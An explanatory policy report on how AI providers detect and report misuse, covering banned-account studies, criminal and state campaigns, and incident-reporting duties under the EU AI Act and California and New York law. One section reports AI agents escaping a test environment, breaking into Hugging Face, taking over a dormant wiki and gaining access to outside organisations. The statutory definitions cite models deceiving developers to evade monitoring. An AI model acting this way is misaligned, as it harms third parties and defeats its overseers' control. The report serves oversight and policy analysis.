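Under the loose rule, the company reports five more attackers to the police, along with 1,945 more people who were not going to attack anyone, or 389 for each additional attacker. Some of those 1,945 will be novelists or people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. A police visit can be dangerous for somebody in a mental-health crisis, and people who expect a visit may stop talking about such thoughts, even to a chatbot that would have directed them to a doctor.

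Reaching an attacker may also fail to stop them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police would have had about eight months to act, but British Columbia would still have to show that the police could and would have used the information effectively.

These are good reasons not to report every violent conversation, but they don't justify the secrecy about how OpenAI made the decision. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed a compromise in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone informed the police. Clinicians or crisis workers might recognise a real threat better than a company's reviewers, and could offer help where a police visit would be excessive. But more people would read private conversations. If OpenAI publishes how many accounts it refers and what happens after each referral, outsiders can replace the invented figures above with real ones.

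Companies have much less to decide about child sexual abuse material than about possible violence. Software can compare an uploaded image with known illegal images, while a reviewer trying to predict violence has nothing comparable to check a conversation against. US law also requires providers to report the abuse material they find. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

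### What 832 banned accounts show

Most published evidence on misuse consists of individual cases. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is more systematic, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and gave each attacker a risk score.

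The most common use of AI, by 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%), was to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, but over the year use shifted from getting into systems towards working inside them. The share of attackers with a medium or higher risk score also rose, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

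The 832 accounts are the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, not a random sample. Anthropic banned others for malicious cyber activity in the same period. Someone banned immediately after asking for one piece of malicious code may have left too little to analyse, so long campaigns may be overrepresented. The 67.3% is therefore a share of well-documented, detected offenders, not of everyone who misuses Claude for hacking.

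Selection could also explain part of the rise. Suppose the first six months contain 100 accounts, 33 of them at medium risk or above. If better automatic blocking then stops half of the 67 low-risk accounts before they leave a detailed record, and nothing else changes, the share at medium risk or above rises to about 50% although no attacker has become more dangerous. There is no evidence that this happened, and the increase fits other reports of attackers giving AI more difficult work. But the figures alone cannot separate a change in attackers from a change in which attackers Anthropic catches and documents.

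Despite this limitation, the study's findings about risk are useful for enforcement. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to decide whom to investigate first. An espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, similar to the number used by many medium-risk attackers. Knowing whether an attacker used chat, an API or a coding tool did not help identify the dangerous ones either. The best sign of a dangerous attacker was software built around the model to link the stages of an attack with little human input.

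### How long attackers went unnoticed

A ban prevents more harm the earlier it comes, and two cases in Anthropic's September report suggest that it can come late.

GTG-20006 is an espionage group that targeted governments, diplomats and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The case study doesn't give the date of the group's first request to Claude. Investigators found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. Before Anthropic stopped it, the group took mail records from at least eight of them, obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority, and spent several days analysing stolen software for a drone's vision system.

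Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. This gives some outside confirmation that the campaign was real, but it doesn't confirm how much Claude contributed. If the group lost access to Claude, it would lose the model that ran much of its work, but it would still have the data it had stolen and the tools it had finished.

In the other case, Anthropic suspects the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They stole AI keys from several of their victims and used one for roughly three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

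Three weeks is much longer than the affiliates needed for an attack. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Detecting the stolen key after a day would have been too late for victims like these, but could have protected organisations that the thieves attacked in the second and third weeks. To protect the first victim, the provider has to block the harmful request itself, or the key's owner has to notice the theft almost immediately.

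The words "disrupted" and "blocked" in such reports can make the outcome sound better than it was. Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts and contacted victims, but only after the affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records.

Influence operations move more slowly and may be visible for longer. OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers two cases. One is an Iranian campaign that used seven invented journalists to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The campaign therefore lasted about 15 months, although the operators may not have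 used ChatGPT throughout.

### The misuse that nobody counts

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Published cases are good evidence that a certain kind of misuse has happened, but not of how often it happens.

The offenders in these reports may also be unusually careless, because more careful criminals are less likely to appear in them. In a romance scam that OpenAI attributes to a group in Cambodia, some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates left login details and server addresses exposed.

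Even for known cases, the harm is hard to measure. The romance scammers' messages suggested they were in touch with hundreds of targets at a time and earned thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses. The evidence is stronger when someone else has seen the same operation. In another scam in OpenAI's report, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts about it.

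In principle, companies could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a provider finds 40 criminal operations that used its model, police forces find 30 without the provider's help, and ten operations are on both lists. The provider found ten of the 30 operations on the police list, which suggests that it catches about a third of all such operations. If so, its 40 cases imply a total of about 120. The two lists together contain 60, so neither the provider nor the police found the other 60 or so.

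This estimate of undetected misuse works only if the two lists are independent. If the provider tips off the police, the lists overlap more and the estimate becomes too low. It is also too low if both mainly catch careless offenders. Companies would therefore have to record who first discovered each case. Ban totals can't replace the estimate, because a provider that bans twice as many accounts may have twice as much misuse or a monitor that catches twice as large a share.

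### Where offenders go after a refusal or a ban

Some offenders return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that reappeared after the company had acted against it. This time it used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models.

Other users carry on without the provider. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports also mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned this only because the user came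 back to ChatGPT for editing.

A ban also has less effect when AI does only a small part of the work. The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk notes that much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research. Closing the operators' ChatGPT accounts would make forged documents and scripts harder to produce, but the centre could continue. The operators had already used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

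Hackers who lose an account can switch to cheap open models or illegal resellers, both of which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked to the recent rise in attacks in its November 2026 findings. The findings don't prove that bans drove attackers there, since low prices would attract them anyway.

A provider can still act against resold access by closing the accounts or keys a reseller uses. This cuts off all of the reseller's customers at once, until it finds new accounts or keys. Resellers are also unreliable. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. An attacker who runs a downloaded open model can't be cut off or cheated in these ways.

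## Duties to monitor and report in the European Union

OpenAI decided for itself whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and providers largely choose which cases of misuse to publish. The EU AI Act requires some providers to keep monitoring their products after sale and to report serious incidents to an authority, but these duties cover only certain products and certain kinds of harm.

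One set of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as recruitment software or face recognition. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor these systems once they are on the market. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful.

Article 55 of the Act places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

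Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

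Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines in days. The table's rules for high-risk systems come mainly from the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Most of its rules for models come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Code by the law firm act legal.

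| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Provider |
| To whom | Authority of the country where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| When the clock starts | On becoming aware of the serious incident | On becoming aware that the model was involved |
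| Causal link | Established or reasonably likely; for a death, suspicion is enough | Established or reasonably suspected |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
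| Updates | No fixed schedule | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states.

### Monitoring a high-risk system after sale

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The requirements include managing the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and resisting outsiders' attempts to manipulate the system, so a provider that looked only for technical faults would miss part of what the Act requires.

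The provider of a face-recognition system could ask its customers how often their staff searched at night or searched repeatedly for the same person. Police customers might not answer, because the monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers. The provider may therefore not learn about some of the uses with the greatest potential for abuse.

Each provider also needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the mandatory template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

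### Awareness and causal link

The 15-day deadline in Article 73 is an outer limit. A provider must report immediately after establishing that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Suppose a water company, the deployer, uses an AI safety system to protect its pumps from overload. An intruder takes over the company's account and wrecks the pumps beyond repair. The company notices on 1 March but doesn't tell the provider until 4 March. Under Article 73, the report is due within two days of when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. That means 6 March if the two days run from when the provider found out, but 3 March, before the provider had heard anything, if they run from when the deployer did.

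The later date seems more reasonable, because "where applicable" probably refers to cases where the deployer reports instead of the provider. A careful provider would still require its customers by contract to tell it about incidents immediately. The two-day limit might not apply if the water supply recovered within a week, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The damage to the pumps could then fall under the 15-day limit for serious harm to property.

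Article 73 sets no deadline that runs from the date of the harm. A provider that knows somebody was injured, but hasn't examined whether its system contributed, could argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident, because the definition requires a causal link. The argument is weaker after a death, when the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After misuse, the provider will want to fix the weakness quickly. Blocking the intruder's login leaves the system unchanged, but replacing a failed filter might destroy evidence. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so it can notify the authority, save a copy of the old version and then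 make the repair.

### What deployers and authorities must do

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties under Article 73, including the deadlines. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the Commission's draft guidance similarly has deployers act if providers stay silent. If the provider answers but refuses to report, the deployer does not take over its duties, but should still inform the authority of the incident.

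This works well when an outsider attacks the deployer, as in the water company's case, but less well when the misuse comes from within, because the deployer then has to report its own employee or even management.

The authority has seven days after receiving a provider's report to take appropriate measures. Under the EU's general rules on product safety, these can include taking a dangerous product off the market. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect them. These measures suit faulty products better than crimes. The authority could make the provider of the pump system improve its login, but the police would have to catch the intruder.

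Under the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office instead. This applies to many high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then informs the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a US provider had its representative in Ireland and the victim lived in Portugal, the Irish authority would receive the information. The Omnibus doesn't expressly require the AI Office to tell the Portuguese authority too.

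### Reports on the most capable models

The Code divides reporting into stages. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the provider has found through its monitoring. A provider that lacks some of this information at first must record that it is missing. act legal points out that the Commission's template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

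Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that a criminal used its model to break into a hospital's network. If this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is due by 6 March and the first update four weeks later. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 May, it has until 19 July to send the final report, about four and a half months after it learned of the break-in.

These deadlines don't make a provider notice misuse any sooner. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. A provider that noticed nothing during that time and then took the full five days to report would still meet the deadline, about 26 days after the misuse began.

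Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years, but this requirement does not recover logs they have already deleted. According to act legal, the Commission therefore considers it essential to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but signing it doesn't guarantee compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

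### Whether misuse counts as an incident

Suppose the employee in the earlier example, who used a face-recognition system to look for a former partner, finds that person and seriously injures them. The harm is severe enough to meet the threshold for reporting, and the words "directly or indirectly" could cover the system's part in it. But the system did not malfunction, so whether the provider must report the injury depends on whether deliberate abuse of a working system counts as an "incident" of that system.

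There are good reasons to think that misuse of a working system can count as a serious incident. The definition covers "an incident or malfunctioning", and "incident" would be redundant if it meant only malfunctions. A broad reading also fits the purpose of the duty. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and enabling quick action among the aims. If reports covered only malfunctions, they would not alert authorities to systems that work well but are easy to abuse.

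On the other hand, the definition requires an incident "of an AI system", and a burglary committed with a working drill is not normally an incident of the drill. Lawmakers also named misuse where they clearly meant to cover it, as in the rules on risk management, but not in Article 3(49). A very broad reading could oblige providers to report crimes that reveal nothing about their products.

A sensible test for reporting is whether the misuse exposed a weakness in the system. If the software let the employee skip the required confirmation of the match by two people, the authority needs to know, because other customers probably have the same problem. If two colleagues conspired and the software did everything the Act requires, the case for a report is much weaker. The intruder at the water company is closer to the first situation, since the Act requires systems to resist such attacks.

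The Act's wording doesn't settle this. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. The Commission's guidance is meant to clarify these terms with practical examples, but it cannot bind the courts.

The Code suggests more clearly that deliberate misuse of general-purpose models can be reportable. It requires root-cause analysis to cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", which include jailbreaks. Its five-day category also includes cyberattacks, which suggests that it covers break-ins committed with a model as well as thefts from the provider. However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's definition to providers that haven't signed it.

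For these models, the required level of harm may exclude more misuse than the word "incident" does. The thief in the stolen-key example took 2,140 customer records. That could be a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, reportable within 15 days, or a serious cybersecurity breach, reportable within five, so a cautious provider would report it within five. The users of the fake dating apps probably each lost a modest sum, and it is unclear whether many small losses together count as serious harm to property.

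The Act also would not have required a report when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, even if the user had lived in Europe, because nobody had yet been harmed. The duty could have arisen only after the shooting, and only if OpenAI had reason to suspect that its model had contributed.

### Near misses

A near miss falls outside the definition because it causes none of the listed harms. In the stolen-key example, the monitor blocked the attempt to connect to Clinic Y. That attempt alone would not oblige the provider to report it, although it might be better evidence of the thief's aims than the successful break-in.

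Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, that the Act does not mention near misses but the Code mentions them in three places. Under the Code, near misses can oblige a provider to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and they help it identify systemic risks. According to act legal's summary, the patterns in a final incident report can also include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss only when the provider updates its report on the model, or after a related attack has succeeded.

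The Code also suggests where providers might look for misuse outside their own logs. Hennis mentions software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. Checking these sources could also reveal misuse of an open-weight model, though usually not who was responsible.

### A ban that depends on correcting misuse

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended such use. The ban applies if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

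The Omnibus lists filters, abuse detection and complaint channels as examples of safeguards. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also need ways to follow up on cases of misuse. Which measures are reasonable depends on how the provider distributes the system, so developers of open-weight models would not have to take measures that only the operator of a hosted service can take.

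If the provider of such an image generator ignores complaints about misuse, the product could become illegal. The ban applies even if no one has shown that a "serious incident" took place, but it doesn't require the provider to report each case to an authority.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone them. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for the logging duties. Until then, it is hard to see which provider would have to report under Article 73. The guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before the first of these dates, which also suggests that lawmakers expected the duties to matter only from that first date. The deployer's duties in Article 26 start on the same two dates.

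The guidance on Article 73 is late. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

Article 55 is therefore the only one of these reporting duties with much practical effect today. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, and order it to reduce risks or restrict the model's availability. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

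The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts. If a company refuses to comply, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any fine.

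### The first reports and inquiries

The cases that have tested these rules so far involved AI agents acting on their own rather than people misusing AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

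OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission confirmed the report on 7 September. Hennis doubts that the Act required it, since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. One reason to report anyway is that, under the Code, "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". But OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before speaking publicly. Neither the company nor the Commission disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. The filing is also weak evidence of how providers will treat misuse that never becomes public.

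In October the Commission revealed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring use also matters for misuse, although the incidents happened in tests.

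Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could begin in December or January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) dispute whether it covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as failures to assess risks during internal research. A criminal's use of a model already on sale would not raise this problem, since the exemption covers only research and testing before a model reaches the market. The dispute would then more likely be about whether the harm was serious enough and whether the model had helped to cause it.

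## Duties to report in the United States and other countries

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers in general to report dangerous incidents. California was the first state to pass a law that does, and New York and Illinois have followed. The California and New York laws are about catastrophes, so they leave out nearly all the misuse providers have described in their own reports.

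### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and operations used for later fine-tuning count towards it. All frontier developers must report incidents, but some other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

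It isn't always clear which companies are frontier developers under SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Other companies may have passed the law's computation threshold without publishing how much they used.

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

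- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

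A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
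- evading the control of its developer or user

A terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon could therefore cause a reportable incident. Someone who steals the weights could too, but only if a person is hurt as a result. LawAI points out that a cyberattack or theft in which a human directs the model falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large it is.

The wording is unclear about small harms from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model gives a terrorist expert-level help with a pathogen, and the attack makes three people ill. On one reading, the catastrophic risk never materialised, because more than 50 people would have to die or be seriously injured. On another, the risk was real and the three illnesses resulted from it. The first reading fits the words better, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

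California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn about dangerous users. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

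The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million for the same company.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, adopted California's thresholds and most of its definitions, including the four kinds of critical safety incident. On incident reporting, the New York and California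 laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and the regulator's powers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
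| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, plus the 72-hour report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Regulator can add detailed rules | No broad power | Yes |

The start of the reporting period can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer sees strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. If the first signs were enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 March. California's could be as late as 4 April if a developer "discovers" an incident only when it confirms it. New York's wording gives a developer less reason to delay investigating.

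New York's new office can also require more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The violations Wiley lists all concern large frontier developers, so a smaller developer may have a duty to report but face no fine for failing to do so.

Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. In the coding assistant example, the RAISE Act would therefore not require the software firm or AWS, which hosts the model, to report anything, although either may know more about the misuse than the model's developer.

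Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the New York and Illinois frameworks followed California's example.

These state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. Both laws already let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state designates one that is at least about as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports.

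### Federal bills and older duties

The United States has no federal reporting rule for AI incidents yet. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026), describes a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would create a duty of care and let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. As described, the first bill concerns what models do by themselves, so it might cover misuse only if the misuse also revealed dangerous behaviour by the model itself.

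Several older duties already cover some incidents involving AI:

- **Securities law:** a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors.
- **Data-breach law:** all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require a notice to a regulator.
- **Sector rules:** federal statutes impose similar duties on certain companies in areas such as healthcare and finance.
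- **Consumer protection:** the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its product, for example by concealing a known weakness.

Most of these duties fall on the company that suffered the break-in. If Shop X in the stolen-key example had American customers, it might have to notify them about the stolen records. The AI provider probably would not have to, because the thief broke into the shop's systems, not the provider's. The shop might not know that AI was involved.

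In the United States, a provider that finds child sexual abuse material must report it, regardless of the number of victims or the amount of damage. American law does not similarly require providers to report misuse for hacking or fraud that they find.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier AI developer. They looked for four elements in each reporting duty: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if it lacks any of the four.

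They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting. Nineteen of these state no consequence for a failure to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Three have both a stated consequence and such a deadline. Two are EU rules, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives public bodies in the judiciary 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI.

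Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada's lack of a reporting duty helps explain why, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, its ministers could only summon OpenAI and threaten new legislation.

Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding rule in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Existing reporting duties mostly fall on others, such as banks, online platforms and public bodies, and often use channels created by earlier laws. Even a serious AI incident may therefore trigger no duty to report if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

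For misuse, however, the older channels have the advantage that reports come from where the harm appears, so they can include attacks with open-weight models, which no provider sees. Schwab and colleagues do not discuss this advantage. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion. India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations should report within six hours. A bank or victim may still be unable to tell which model the offender used, or whether the offender used one at all.

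South Korea regulates AI developers more than most countries do. Its AI Framework Act and the decree under it set a threshold of training computation and impose binding obligations on providers, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The survey found only one reporting provision, in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. These ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. This trigger is unusually broad because concern about a possible incident is enough, but the guidelines specify no consequence for companies that fail to report. A draft notice for developers above the computation threshold was out for consultation when the survey appeared in August, and may close part of the gap.

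The survey did not cover China. Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service to act against the user, for example with a warning, a restriction or a suspension. The provider must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The article sets no minimum level of harm and no deadline in days. It applies to services for the public in mainland China and covers ordinary fraud and hacking, which California's law does not cover. But Chinese law also treats some political speech as illegal, so the duty can expose dissidents.

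### One campaign under three laws

The data thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters are a useful test of these laws because they were serious, involved heavy use of AI and had human criminals behind them. No authority has published a view on whether Anthropic had to report them. The comparison below is original analysis that applies the wording of the laws to the published facts, and a court or regulator might decide differently.

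Besides taking the terabyte of data from a technology company, attackers gained access to airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records and stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider, according to Anthropic. Attackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in people's homes. AI agents did nearly all the work in one of the thefts, but Anthropic says people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took in most of the operations in its report. Anthropic mentions no deaths or injuries and gives no total for the losses.

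**European Union.** The first question is whether the harm fits one of the categories in Article 3(49).

- *Death or serious harm to health:* nothing suggests either.
- *Critical infrastructure:* a claim to control home chargers is not a serious and irreversible disruption. It is at most a near miss.
- *Fundamental rights:* this category probably applies. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, the attackers stole identity and payment records on a large scale, and one of the victims was a French retail chain.
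- *Property or the environment:* extortion and the cost of recovery could amount to serious harm to property, but the published facts don't settle it.

The thefts would also count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice if that category covers attacks on third parties. A provider that had signed the Code would then have had five days to report, and any other provider would have had to report without undue delay. Both conclusions assume that deliberate misuse counts as an "incident" of the model, which the Act leaves open.

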